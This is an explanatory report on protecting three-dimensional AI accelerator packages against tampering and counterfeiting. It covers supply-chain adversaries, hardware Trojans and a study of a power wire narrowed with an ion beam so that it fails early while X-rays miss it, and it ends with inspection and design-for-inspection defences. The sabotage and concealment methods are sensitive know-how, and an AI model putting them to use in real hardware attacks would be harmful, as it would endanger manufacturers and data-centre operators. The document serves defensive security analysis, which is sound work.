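# Securing three-dimensional semiconductor packaging against tampering and counterfeiting

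## How a three-dimensional chip package is built and who could tamper with it

A chip package is the housing that protects a piece of silicon and connects it to a circuit board. For decades, most packages held a single die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, but processors for artificial intelligence have become too large for this design. Lithography machines can only print dies up to a certain size, and larger dies are more likely to contain a fatal defect. Designers therefore divide a big processor among several smaller dies, called chiplets, and put them in one package with the memory they need. In 2.5D integration, the dies sit side by side on a shared wiring layer, while in 3D integration they are stacked. Large AI accelerators now often use both.

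A three-dimensional package is harder to trust than an ordinary chip. It can pass through more firms, each of which could alter, replace or copy a part or read secrets from it, and once the package is finished, its dies can't be seen without special equipment. Manufacturers test whether packages work. Showing that a package contains the right parts and nothing else is a separate task, called assurance, and the methods for it are much less mature.

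### From design file to data centre

According to AMD, its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator combines eight compute dies, two dies that hold cache and the on-package network, and twelve stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package. Each HBM stack is made of memory dies and sits right beside the processor. The package uses CoWoS-L, a variant of Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), the 2.5D process of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Nvidia, AMD's main rival, says more about its suppliers. In *Business*, a chapter of its annual filing for fiscal 2026, Nvidia names TSMC and Samsung for wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung for memory, CoWoS for packaging, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly, testing and packaging of the final products. An accelerator like the MI455X has to go through a similar supply chain.

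Building a three-dimensional chip package starts with a design file. The design team describes the circuit in code, adds ready-made blocks licensed from other firms, and uses software to turn the result into a layout, a drawing of every shape on every layer of the die. Halder and Ray point out in *Securing the Interconnect in Heterogeneous 3DICs* that a licensed block could already contain a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the hardware.

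The foundry makes masks from the layout, prints the wafers and runs the first electrical tests. *ToSHI*, a threat analysis by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues from the University of Florida, notes that the foundry holds the full layout and the test patterns, and runs a confidential process outside the design house's control. A dishonest foundry could add circuitry to a die, print more dies than the customer ordered and sell the surplus, or pass the layout to a competitor. The last two would leave no mark on the dies the customer receives.

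A separate memory maker builds each memory stack by placing DRAM dies on a base die and connecting them with through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical metal columns that run through the silicon. Each of the MI455X's twelve stacks has a 2,048-bit interface, twice as wide as the previous generation's, and together they hold 432 gigabytes. A model's weights and its users' data pass through the base dies, so a Trojan there would be well placed to copy or corrupt both. The base die is also gaining circuitry. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes a design by the chip company Marvell that moves the memory controller off the accelerator and into a custom base die, and reports that Nvidia has announced custom HBM for its Feynman generation.

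Manufacturers stack some of the logic dies before 2.5D assembly begins. AMD joins its stacked compute dies by hybrid bonding, in which copper pads on one die fuse directly to copper pads on the next without solder. Hybrid bonding fits more connections into the same area than bumps do. Intel's Granite Rapids server processors use bumps 45 micrometres apart, centre to centre, and Ahmad and colleagues describe trials at 25 micrometres. TSMC's hybrid bonds reached 6 micrometres in 2025, with 4.5 planned for 2029, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). On a square grid, 6 micrometres gives about 28,000 connections per square millimetre, against about 490 at 45 micrometres. TSMC treats this stacking as part of wafer processing and can then send the finished stack on to CoWoS. After bonding, the facing surfaces are very hard to examine without destroying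 the stack.

The interposer is the layer beneath the dies that wires them together. According to TSMC's product page *CoWoS*, a silicon interposer can cover about 2,700 square millimetres, 3.3 times the area that a lithography machine exposes at once. For larger packages, TSMC recommends either an interposer of polymer and copper or CoWoS-L. The polymer and copper interposer has redistribution layers (RDLs), metal layers that carry signals and power sideways, with lines 2 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres apart. CoWoS-L adds small embedded silicon bridges with sub-micrometre wires where two dies need a dense connection. Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), in *3D Integration*, distinguish passive interposers, which hold wires and perhaps a few discrete devices, from active ones, which also contain logic. The distinction matters for security because a Trojan that computes anything needs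 transistors, and a passive interposer has no others to hide them among.

In CoWoS, the assembler places the logic dies and HBM stacks on a wafer of interposers and joins them with tiny solder joints called microbumps. It then cuts the wafer into modules and mounts each one on a substrate, a miniature circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for the server's board. Vashistha and colleagues observe that the position of the wires and TSVs gives clues to what each chiplet does, so a firm that only makes interposers can learn a good deal without handling a logic die. The assembler handles the parts themselves and could swap a good die for an inferior or doctored one.

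Final test comes next, and the chip may also receive its identity at this stage. The MI455X contains a root of trust, the component that must work correctly for the rest of the system to be secure, and supports a standard protocol for proving a device's identity. Such schemes usually rely on a secret key inside the chip. If a machine on the test floor writes that key into the chip, whoever runs the machine can keep a copy. A key that the chip generates itself avoids this problem. After testing, the accelerator goes onto a board, into a server and on to a data centre, sometimes through distributors who could substitute a used or relabelled part. Its owner then has it for years without supervision.

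### Four adversaries

A malicious chiplet supplier controls the design of one die and delivers it as a black box. Halder and Ray give the example of an accelerator chiplet whose hidden logic monitors exchanges of encryption keys on the vertical links of a stack. The supplier doesn't need to break in, because the customer installs the die and connects it to the others. But the die must do its advertised job and pass the customer's tests, and the supplier may know little about the package it will go into.

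A malicious foundry or assembler holds other companies' designs and parts. *Physical Security Roadmap for Heterogeneous Integration Technology* (Khan, Xi and Asadizanjani, 2022) lists both an untrusted foundry and a rogue employee of a trusted one as threats. The rogue employee seems to be the more useful case for AI accelerators, because a leading manufacturer would have a great deal to lose from deliberately sabotaging its customers.

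Someone can steal a design or secret without altering the chip. Someone at the foundry might copy a file, or a rival might buy the product, grind it down layer by layer and photograph it. Inspecting the delivered chips would not reveal either theft. Splitting a design across several dies makes this kind of theft slightly easier, because the connections between functions run through a separate interposer, where they are easier to trace than inside a single die. Once the chiplets are sold openly, a copyist could also make an interposer and assemble a clone.

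The last adversary is the owner of the device, who has unlimited time and no need to hide. Vashistha and colleagues list X-ray machines, photon emission microscopes and electron microscopes among the owner's possible tools, all of which the industry developed to find faults. Security is ordinarily meant to protect the owner, but with AI accelerators the owner can become the adversary, because a government or a model developer may want reliable information from a chip in someone else's building. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* warns that the US government may require tracking and throttling mechanisms that disable a chip when they detect an unauthorised location or use. An owner subject to such a rule would have a clear motive to defeat the mechanism.

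None of the four is the company whose name is on the package. Most of the research treats that company as trustworthy, but not every buyer does. According to the same report, after US proposals for mandatory features in chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether Nvidia's H20 accelerator had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia replied that its chips contain none. Proof that a chip matches its design would do little to reassure a buyer with that worry.

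### Three levels of analysis

Vashistha and colleagues describe threats to the chiplet, the interposer and the whole package, and their assumptions about who is honest change from level to level. For chiplets, they trust only the company that designs the package and the software tools used to design the chiplets. The threats at this level are Trojans, copying and counterfeits, including surplus, cloned and recycled dies. Chiplets are also hard for the package designer to check because their makers keep the layouts and test patterns as trade secrets, a problem that recurs at the other levels.

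They describe three scenarios for the interposer. In the first, only the interposer foundry is dishonest, and it can insert Trojans, weaken the wiring or leak the design. In the second, the assembler and final tester are dishonest too, so they can work out how the whole package functions and place a stealthier Trojan. In the third, the entire production line is honest, and the threat is reverse engineering by a distributor or user. A company without factories that buys its interposers and assembly from outside falls under the second scenario. For accelerators on CoWoS, a single firm often does all this work, because TSMC can make the logic dies and the interposer and also package them. Halder and Ray stress that splitting production among many firms makes oversight harder. Concentrating production in one firm removes some of the handovers between firms, but it lets that firm see everything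 except the insides of the memory. Nothing suggests that TSMC abuses this position; the concern is only what would follow if someone there did.

At the level of the package, Vashistha and colleagues assume that a bad chiplet may have got through, or that the designer had no trusted source for the part. Such a chiplet could read data meant for its neighbours, change it in transit, or impersonate another chiplet. It also sits far closer to its neighbours than a chip on a circuit board would, which improves its chances of picking up side channels, the physical effects such as heat or emitted fields that reveal what a circuit is computing. They think it unlikely that an assembler would overproduce whole packages, since it would have to obtain the extra chiplets first. (Their own summary of the second interposer scenario lists overproduction all the same.)

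Khan and colleagues, from the same institute, examine more closely what an attacker could do at each step of making the interposer. They call photolithography the most vulnerable step and rank the others mainly by how likely someone is to notice the tampering.

| Fabrication step | What an attacker could change | Likely result | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photolithography | Replace the mask with an altered one | Leaked data, stolen design or a Trojan on every wafer | Most vulnerable step |
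| Oxidation | Time and temperature, hence thickness of the insulation around TSVs | Current leakage, short circuits after long use | High |
| Deposition | Thickness of the thin titanium and copper layer that lines a TSV | Cracks, early breakdown | High |
| Etching and copper filling | Shape of the trench, voids in the copper | Delay or failure; X-rays can reveal voids | Moderate |
| Polishing and underfill | Process settings | Warping and cracks that later steps expose | Low |

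Only the mask attack can add a function. The others make a part fail early, which an attacker might want in a weapon or a power station and which would be a costly nuisance in a data centre. The ranking is a judgement by specialists, and Khan and colleagues carried out none of these attacks. Their reason for rating oxidation highly also looks doubtful. They write that nobody measures the oxide's thickness afterwards, but many chip factories routinely measure thickness, which should reduce the threat there.

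### Trigger, payload and the limits of testing

A typical hardware Trojan has a trigger, the condition that switches it on, and a payload, the effect it then has. Vashistha and colleagues mention payloads that shut a system down, intercept encryption keys or bias the output of a neural network. A trigger might be a rare value on a bus or a counter that reaches a large number. Some Trojans have no trigger, such as a wire manufactured slightly too thin.

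Stacking adds ways to trigger a Trojan that a single die does not offer. Halder and Ray list temperatures and voltages found only in a stack, patterns of signals on TSVs, and specific exchanges between chiplets. A Trojan that depends on one of these would stay inactive while the foundry tested the die on the wafer, because the condition does not exist until after assembly. Knechtel and colleagues cite earlier work on heat as a trigger, which suits 3D stacks well because they are hard to cool.

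Factory tests are bad at catching these attacks because test engineers derive their patterns from the design, choosing them so that a broken wire or a dead transistor will produce a wrong output. A Trojan consists of parts that are not in the design, so test engineers have no patterns aimed at it. The tests are also unlikely to trigger it by chance. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, there are 2⁶⁴ possibilities, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a tester that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to try them all. The foundry also has the test patterns, so an attacker who works there can pick a value that the tests never use.

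High yield therefore does not show that packages are free of tampering. TrendForce reports that more than 98 per cent of TSMC's largest CoWoS packages in volume production come out good, but a package with a dormant Trojan would be counted among them. Sabotage that degrades a package is hard to recognise for a different reason. Khan and colleagues remark that defects are so common in packages that an engineer who found a malicious one would probably take it for an accident.

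Other methods examine the hardware more directly, but each needs something the buyer may lack. An engineer can compare a chip's power use or emissions with those of a "golden" chip known to be clean, but if the foundry is the suspect, it is unclear where a clean chip would come from. An engineer can also thin a die, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the picture with the layout. This works for a company checking its own die, but a package designer who buys chiplets from others does not have their layouts. According to Vashistha and colleagues, no organization exists that could do the comparison for the designer, a gap they call a "void".

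Destructive inspection is also limited to samples. If an attacker doctors 10 packages in a batch of 10,000 and the customer cuts open 20 at random, the chance of finding a doctored one is at most about 2 per cent. An assembler who swaps dies in a few packages bound for one customer is therefore much harder to catch by sampling than someone who alters a mask, which affects every unit it prints. A single sample is enough to reveal an altered mask if the examiner can recognise the change.

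### What has happened outside the laboratory

Counterfeiting of ordinary packaged chips is common, and Vashistha and colleagues call it a billion-dollar business. They expect less trade in recycled chiplets, because removing a bare die from a package intact is difficult and a counterfeiter is better off reselling the whole package. Owners also attack their own devices. From 2011, people ran unlicensed software on the Xbox 360 game console by sending its processor a brief electrical pulse as it checked a signature.

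Optical probing, eavesdropping between neighbouring circuits and deliberately induced faults have all worked in laboratories, mostly on conventional chips. No Trojan has been publicly confirmed in the interposer or chiplets of a commercial product. The story cited most often, including by Khan and colleagues, is Bloomberg's report of a tiny malicious chip on Supermicro server motherboards. Supermicro denied the report, as did Apple and Amazon, which it had named as affected, and nobody has publicly produced the chip. The report also concerned a circuit board, where an extra component is much easier to find than inside a package.

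The lack of known cases is hard to interpret. The usual tests would miss a well-designed Trojan, so some could exist undetected. Attackers may also have rarely tried, because they have easier options, above all in software, and altering a chip takes months of preparation with no way to correct a mistake afterwards.

Malicious chiplet suppliers are mostly a future threat. Halder and Ray write that "chiplet marketplaces" are rapidly expanding, citing a US military research programme, AMD's multi-die processors and Intel's stacking technology. AMD's processors are a poor example of a marketplace because AMD designs the logic dies itself, as do the sellers of most other multi-chiplet products. In an accelerator such as the MI455X, the obvious component from an outside supplier is the memory. Custom HBM therefore deserves attention, because it would add much more logic, possibly from another designer,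 to the part of the package that all the data passes through.

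## A weakened power wire that X-rays may miss

A passive interposer contains only wires, so an attacker has nowhere to hide a malicious circuit but can still sabotage the wires. In *Lurking in the Shadows*, Yahyaei, Rothe and colleagues (2025) studied a Trojan in which an attacker narrows a power wire in a CoWoS interposer so that it wears out early. The Trojan needs no trigger, and the package works normally until the wire fails.

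The team, from the University of Florida, TU Dresden and New York University Abu Dhabi, presented the work in October 2025 at PAINE, a conference on the physical inspection of electronics. They argue that such a wire could fail within about a day of use and that X-ray inspection of the finished package would probably miss it. Both claims rest on simulations. The case that X-rays would miss the wire is fairly strong, but it is much less clear that one broken wire would stop an AI accelerator.

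### How current wears out a wire

Electrons flowing through a wire collide with the metal atoms and push some of them along. Engineers call this push the electron wind and the resulting movement of metal electromigration. Over time, atoms leave the cathode, the end where the electrons enter, and pile up at the other end. This puts the metal at the cathode under tension, and if the tension gets high enough, a void opens. In *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems* (2026), Sapatnekar explains that a copper wire has a thin lining that can carry current around a small void, so the wire does not break at once. Its resistance rises as the void grows, and engineers usually count the wire as failed after a rise of 10 per cent.

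Power wires are damaged most because their current always flows in the same direction. Current in a signal wire keeps changing direction, and the reverse flow repairs part of the damage.

The usual estimate of a wire's lifetime is Black's equation, which dates from the 1960s:

lifetime = A j⁻ⁿ exp(Eₐ/kT)

Here j is the current density (current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area), T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Eₐ, the activation energy, is roughly the energy an atom needs to move. Engineers find A and n by experiment, and n normally lies between 1 and 2. With n = 2 and Eₐ = 0.8 electronvolts, the value the PAINE team used, doubling the current density cuts the lifetime to a quarter, and warming the wire from 60 to 100 °C cuts it by a further factor of about twenty. Together, these changes reduce a ten-year lifetime to about six and a half weeks. Narrowing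 a wire raises both its current density and its temperature, since the same current through less metal also produces more heat.

Black's equation is a rough guide. Engineers calibrate it by running single straight wires at temperatures and currents high enough to make them fail within hours, then extrapolate to years of normal use. Real power wires have branches, and for these the equation can even predict the wrong order of failure. In Sapatnekar's example, two segments are joined end to end, electrons flow from the first into the second, and the second carries twice the current density. Black's equation, applied to each segment separately, predicts that the second will fail first. In measurements, the first segment fails before the second, because tension accumulates along the whole wire and is greatest at the cathode.

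Newer models therefore calculate the mechanical stress σ at each point x along the wire:

∂σ/∂t = ∂/∂x [κ(∂σ/∂x + G)]

G represents the electron wind, which is proportional to the current density, and ∂σ/∂x represents the opposing push from atoms that have already piled up. The stress changes at a rate that depends on κ, which rises exponentially with temperature. In a short enough wire, the two forces cancel before a void can open, so the wire never fails from electromigration.

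The difference between the models matters to a saboteur who wants a part to fail at a particular time. *Reliability Based Hardware Trojan Design Using Physics-Based Electromigration Models* (Cook, Sadiqbatcha and colleagues) criticised earlier electromigration Trojans for relying on Black's equation, which made their activation times hard to predict. Chip companies mostly still use the older approach. *Temperature-aware stress-based migration modeling in IC design* (Rothe, Lienig and Sapatnekar, 2025) states that researchers widely accept stress models but that mainstream design software has not adopted them.

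Designers check for electromigration before production. In *Toward Security Closure in the Face of Reliability Effects*, Lienig, Rothe and colleagues (2021) describe their software, which compares the current density in each wire with the foundry's limits and flags the wires at risk. But it checks a design file, so it can't detect a wire that somebody narrows afterwards.

### What one broken wire would do

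*Lurking in the Shadows* describes an attacker who knows the interposer in detail and alters finished devices one at a time, at about one an hour. The attacker uses a focused ion beam, a machine that engineers use to cut and repair circuits. The altered wire has to pass inspection and then fail within 10⁵ seconds of use, which is a little over a day and about 1/3,000 of a ten-year life.

The team modelled an interposer from an earlier academic CoWoS design. It has four metal layers, each a micrometre thick, and power wires 40 micrometres wide. Their first simulation divides a wire into small pieces and calculates the current, heat, stress and movement of atoms together. They assumed an ambient temperature of 60 °C and tried three current densities typical of interposers, from 0.125 to 0.5 million amperes per square centimetre. An unaltered wire barely heats up, and its first void appears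 at the cathode. In an altered wire, current crowds into the narrow part and heats it, so the stress builds up there instead. Once a void opens, even less metal is left to carry the current, which speeds up the damage, so the team treated the wire as failed once the stress reached its critical value.

They also calculated how much more voltage the power grid would lose between the supply and the circuits. Engineers call this loss the IR drop, because it equals current (I) times resistance (R).

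| Condition of the power grid | Average rise in IR drop | Largest rise in IR drop |
|---|---|---|
| One altered wire, still working | 0.10% | 1.02% |
| One altered wire, after it fails | 2.15% | 19.03% |
| Two altered wires, still working | 0.10% | 1.68% |
| Two altered wires, after both fail | 2.47% | 37.27% |

The figures for working wires support the claim that the alteration is hard to detect. It raises the resistance of a 100-micrometre stretch of wire by 10 per cent, but the grid is a mesh, so the current has many other paths. An electrical test would struggle to distinguish a change of 0.1 per cent, or even 1 per cent, from the ordinary variation between parts.

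The same mesh limits the damage. The team thinks a rise of 19.03 per cent may well be enough to cause errors or a shutdown, but that depends on what the percentage measures. It appears to be the increase in the voltage drop itself. If a grid normally loses 5 per cent of its supply voltage, one failed wire would raise the worst loss to just under 6 per cent, and two would raise it to about 7. Sapatnekar gives 10 and 12 per cent of the supply as example limits for a power grid, and by that standard the chip would keep working. If the table instead shows percentages of the supply voltage, a 19 per cent loss would crash most processors. The failure could still spread, because the neighbouring wires would have to carry the failed wire's current and would age faster. That would take longer than the first failure, and the team did not simulate it.

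The model is also small for an AI accelerator. The whole system draws at most 12 amperes, while a large accelerator draws hundreds through a much bigger grid. More wires would make each one less important, but accelerators also run hot, and heat shortens the life of every wire. Determining which effect is larger would require repeating the voltage calculation on a real accelerator's power grid.

### Why microbumps hide wires from X-rays

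An X-ray machine sends a beam through a package and measures how much passes through. Tin absorbs more than copper, and copper much more than silicon. A single picture flattens all the layers into one. In *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration*, Xi, Khan and colleagues consider this insufficient for packages with several dies. Computed tomography takes pictures from many angles as the sample rotates and calculates a three-dimensional image from them.

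Chip packages are hard to image with tomography because they are wide and flat. When the beam runs edge-on, it must cross several centimetres of material instead of a few millimetres, so little of it gets through. A wide sample also can't sit close to the X-ray source without hitting it as it turns, which limits the resolution. Laminography avoids the edge-on views by rotating the package about a tilted axis. But without those views, the image blurs vertically, making it harder to separate a wire from whatever lies just above it.

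In a CoWoS package, microbumps lie just above the interposer's wires. Those in the team's model are 25 micrometres tall. That thickness of tin, the main ingredient of solder, removes about 11 per cent of a 60-kiloelectronvolt X-ray beam, by standard absorption figures, while a micrometre of copper removes about 0.14 per cent. In an X-ray image taken from above, a bump 0.3 micrometres taller than its neighbour therefore changes the picture as much as if the wire were missing entirely.

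Views from other angles help to tell the two apart, but the bumps interfere with those as well. They scatter X-rays onto the wrong parts of the detector. They also absorb low-energy X-rays more readily than high-energy ones, an effect called beam hardening. Reconstruction software often assumes a beam of a single energy, so dense metal appears surrounded by streaks and shadows. Inspectors could therefore miss a change in a wire 40 micrometres wide even with a scanner that resolves one micrometre, because the wire also has to stand out from its surroundings.

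The PAINE team tested this in their second simulation, using a commercial program that produces artificial X-ray scans. They set the resolution to about 0.97 micrometres, the exposure to ten seconds and the rotation to a full circle. They also made inspection easier than it would be in practice by leaving out the larger solder bumps under the interposer, which can block the beam completely, and treating the die above as plain silicon. They kept only the wiring layer with the altered wire and placed it near the interposer's edge, where fewer bumps get in the way. From these scans they concluded that hiding such a Trojan in an interposer is "alarmingly robust".

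Favouring the inspector was the right choice, since a change that stays hidden in a simplified package should be even harder to find in a complete one. However, laboratory scanners can reach finer resolutions than the 0.97 micrometres used in these scans. A simulation can also include only the sources of noise its makers thought of.

A scan of a real accelerator gives some support to the conclusion that microbumps conceal wires. In *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2025) X-rayed an Nvidia Tesla P100, a 2016 accelerator that TSMC packaged with CoWoS. At a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, they could not make out the wiring layers beneath the microbumps. Their image is a vertical slice, in which each layer may be hardly thicker than the resolution, so it doesn't show whether a wide power wire would be visible from above.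 The two papers also share several authors and a simulation program, but the P100 scan is still the best physical evidence here because it doesn't depend on the simulator.

### Other ways of looking inside

Anthony Levi and Gabriel Aeppli take a very different view of what X-rays can do. Their 2022 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, *The Naked Chip*, appeared under the claim that no hardware Trojan can hide from ptychographic X-ray laminography. In ptychography, a narrow beam scans the sample in overlapping spots, and a computer works out the structure from how each spot scatters the beam. The researchers first tried a related method on part of an Intel processor with 22-nanometre technology and produced a detailed three-dimensional image of its wiring.

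An interposer's power wire is far larger, so the method could surely resolve one. But access is difficult because this kind of ptychography uses the beam of a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. It also covers only a small area at a time. It could settle a suspicion about one package but could not screen thousands.

Acoustic microscopes send ultrasound pulses into a sample. The pulses reflect wherever one material meets another, and especially strongly from a gap, so the method is good at finding layers that have separated. According to Xi and colleagues, it can scan a sample a centimetre across in minutes and resolve details of several micrometres. The sample has to sit in liquid, which might damage it. The frequencies that give the sharpest images penetrate the least, so those images show only what lies near the surface. A narrowed wire is hard to detect with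 ultrasound because it lies deep in the package and, until a void opens, has no gap to reflect the sound.

Terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light, pass through plastics and other insulators in ways that reveal something about the material. Craig and Asadi, in *AI-Driven Non-Destructive Characterization for Advanced Packaging*, used them to image a P100 and found that different frequencies brought out different interfaces and anomalies. Such imaging could help show that someone has substituted a cheaper moulding compound or repackaged an old part. It would not help much with wires, because metal blocks the waves, and their wavelength of about 300 micrometres at one terahertz is several times the width of the power wire.

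Combining methods makes sense for ordinary defects. In *Challenges and opportunities in non-destructive characterization of stacked IC packaging*, Varshney, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) compared acoustic microscopy with three-dimensional X-ray imaging on a package with several dies, partly to find out how the two could complement each other. But acoustic and terahertz imaging add little for the narrowed wire, so the inspector has to rely on X-rays. Electron microscopes could easily show the wire, but only after someone had taken the package apart.

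### How a buyer might catch it anyway

The PAINE team did not build an altered interposer, so they have no physical part that passed inspection and then failed. The attack they describe also has practical weaknesses unrelated to imaging.

One is how soon the wire would fail. Manufacturers run sample chips hot for long periods to see how they age, and Craig and Asadi mention a test at 125 °C or more that can last 1,000 hours. By Black's equation, with the team's activation energy, a wire that lasts a day at 60 °C would last less than 20 minutes at 125 °C. It would probably last somewhat longer, because the narrow part is already hotter than its surroundings, but still far less than 1,000 hours. Manufacturers do not test every part this way, but many run expensive chips hot for a shorter period before shipping them, and data centre operators often run new servers at full load for a day or more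 before accepting them. A wire that failed at this stage would cost somebody money but would not disable a working data centre. A failure delayed by months would be more worrying, but it is outside the target the team set.

The method is also slow. At one device an hour, a single ion-beam machine running around the clock would need more than 11 years to alter 100,000 accelerators, the number in a large AI cluster. The method suits an attacker who wants to damage a few chosen computers, and it requires an insider with the design data, an ion-beam machine and access to the right parts. Altering the mask would affect every interposer but be much easier to discover.

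Altering devices one at a time also leaves most of a batch clean, so an inspector could scan many packages of the same model and look for one that differs. This would not require a golden sample. But Xi and colleagues warn that noise and small differences in magnification can look like tampering, and microbumps vary in height from one package to the next. The comparison might still find changes that nobody could see in a single scan.

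After a failure, investigators could also look for voids in the wire. *Elucidating electromigration-induced void failures* (2025) used three-dimensional X-ray microscopy to study voids in solder microbumps without cutting them open. A void in a thin wire would be harder to see than one in a bump, but investigators could open the package, since it would already be worthless. To tell sabotage from an ordinary defect, they would have to compare the wire's shape with the layout.

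### Inspecting the interposer before assembly

The simplest response is to X-ray the interposer before anyone puts dies on it, when the sample is thin and no microbumps or solder are in the way. The PAINE team recommends this step but points out that it requires a trusted company to assemble the package. A dishonest assembler could alter or replace the interposer after the inspection.

A bare interposer would also be easier to examine with an optical microscope. An ion beam normally reaches a buried wire by digging through the insulation above it, which would probably leave a mark that the microscope could find before the dies are attached and cover it.

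Whether X-ray inspection is practical at this stage depends on how much of the interposer has to be scanned. X-ray equipment has become much faster. Semiconductor Engineering's *X-ray Inspection Becoming Essential In Advanced Packaging* reports that cost and slow speed limited the technology's use for years, but that its use is now spreading, including for AI chips. In a 2024 presentation to the IEEE SCV Electronics Packaging Chapter, a local group of engineers, a toolmaker compared a 30-minute scan on its own machine with a four-hour scan on a conventional one, and the faster scan showed cracks more clearly. In another example, a scan took five minutes to find a defect in a redistribution layer of a package that had been run hot. The toolmaker chose these examples itself, and they show accidental damage rather than a deliberately narrowed wire.

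Craig and Asadi describe a scanner that can switch between tomography and laminography. It accepts samples up to 300 millimetres across, the size of a whole wafer of interposers, and reaches a resolution of 0.5 micrometres in under 15 minutes. That time can't apply to the entire wafer at the finest resolution, because the image would be 600,000 pixels wide. The PAINE simulation covered a field of 520 by 130 micrometres. One of TSMC's 2,700-square-millimetre interposers would contain about 40,000 such fields, and scanning one a minute would take four weeks. Real scanners can use larger fields, but inspecting every part of every interposer this finely still looks impractical.

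Inspectors could concentrate on the wires that carry the most current, which the designer can easily list. Cost is less of an obstacle for accelerators than for most chips. Yahyaei and colleagues mention car electronics, where a manufacturer may have to inspect every one of about a million units a year, or one every 32 seconds. A manufacturer can justify half an hour of scanning for an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

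### Designing packages that inspectors can see into

Another approach, called design for inspection, is to change the layout so that X-rays can reveal more of it. *From Evolutionary Algorithms to Analog Design, Electromigration, 3D Integration, and Beyond* (Knechtel, Rothe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a keep-out zone under each microbump. The design software may not place wires in this zone, so no wire is hidden beneath a bump.

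A strict version of this rule would leave much less room for wiring. In the interposer that the PAINE team modelled, the microbumps are 25 micrometres wide and 40 micrometres apart, centre to centre. In a regular grid, they cover about 31 per cent of the area beneath them, which would become unavailable for wiring. The gaps between them are only 15 micrometres wide, so designers would have to split a straight power wire 40 micrometres wide into several thinner wires to avoid running it under the bumps. Some metal would still have to run underneath to supply the bumps with power. The PAINE team also suggests a milder rule, which would keep only high-current wires out of the places where X-rays work badly. That seems more realistic, but it needs good data on where those places are.

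To supply such data, Yahyaei and colleagues propose minimum distances between the parts of a CoWoS package as multiples of the scanner's resolution. They reason that a feature should be at least two or three times larger than the resolution for an inspector to see it clearly, and that defects are usually smaller than the part they affect. They work out the distances for a resolution of 0.5 micrometres. The last column of the table applies the same multiples to 7 micrometres, the resolution they calculated for a production-line scanner.

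| Distance | Multiple of resolution | At 0.5 µm | At 7 µm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between bump centres | 50 | 25 µm | 350 µm |
| Between a bump and the wiring below it | 5 | 2.5 µm | 35 µm |
| Between neighbouring wiring traces | 3 | 1.5 µm | 21 µm |
| Between the centres of neighbouring wires | 3 | 1.5 µm | 21 µm |
| Between wiring and a TSV | 4 | 2 µm | 28 µm |
| Between TSV centres | 75 | 37.5 µm | 525 µm |

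Yahyaei and colleagues present these numbers as an example, and others would have to confirm them by experiment. At 0.5 micrometres, many current designs would meet the rules, including Intel's bumps at 45 micrometres and TSMC's polymer interposers, with lines 2 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres apart. At 7 micrometres, no modern package could comply, because designers would have to space the microbumps about ten times further apart than they do now. The rules are therefore useful only to a manufacturer that can run slow, fine scans.

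Yahyaei and colleagues then tested which design features most affect whether a defect is visible. They put a defect in one microbump and simulated scans of about 40 versions of the package, around 15 per cent of the possible combinations. The versions differed in the height and spacing of the bumps, the thickness of the interposer and the density of the underfill, the material that fills the gaps around the bumps. Each scan used only ten views with one-second exposures, to imitate a production line. They used a machine learning model to estimate each feature's effect on whether the defective bump stood out from the normal ones. Bump height had the largest estimated effect, followed by interposer thickness, bump spacing and underfill density.

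This ranking is of limited use for detecting a narrowed power wire and could even mislead. The researchers call the first result predictable, since a larger bump makes a defect inside it easier to see. But a larger bump also absorbs and scatters more X-rays, which should make a wire underneath it harder to see. If manufacturers optimise a package for finding bad bumps, they could make bad wires harder to find. Similar simulations with altered wires would show whether the two goals conflict.

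Packages are getting denser. The sub-micrometre wires in CoWoS-L's bridges may already be too close together for the rule at 0.5 micrometres. TSMC's hybrid bonds are 6 micrometres apart, less than a quarter of the distance that the rules require between bumps. Hybrid bonding should help by removing the solder, but copper pads that close together create other problems. Yahyaei and colleagues expect design rules for inspection to need constant revision as packages change.

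## Comparing manufactured chips with their design files

The circuits in a processor die are far smaller than an interposer's micrometre-wide wires, and too small for ordinary X-ray scanners to resolve. A buyer can check whether a foundry built a die as designed by sacrificing one sample, photographing its circuits with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the design file. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) and found 37 of 40 planted changes.

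They also published their pictures. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found the three missing changes in those pictures. But they also found that an attacker could make changes practically invisible by choosing them carefully.

### Planting the changes

The logic in a digital chip consists mostly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do something simple, such as turning a 1 into a 0. A foundry's library holds hundreds of types. Layout software arranges the cells in rows and fills the gaps with filler cells, which compute nothing. An attacker at the foundry could replace filler cells with working ones, or swap a working cell for a different one of the same size.

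Thorben Moos had designed the four chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre technology. He couldn't alter the finished chips, so he altered their design files. In each file, he changed four working cells to filler and six to cells of another type, so the chip seemed to have four added cells and six replaced ones compared with its file. His colleagues on the "blue team" had to find these differences without knowing where they were.

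This tests the comparison as well as altering real chips would, and it costs far less. But Moos placed the changes at random, and they do not form a working Trojan. A Trojan with a trigger would probably need many cells, and an inspector has to find only one of them. If each of ten cells had a 50% chance of going unnoticed, all ten would go unnoticed in fewer than one in a thousand inspections. However, a skilled attacker would pick changes that are hard to see.

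### From silicon to a list of suspects

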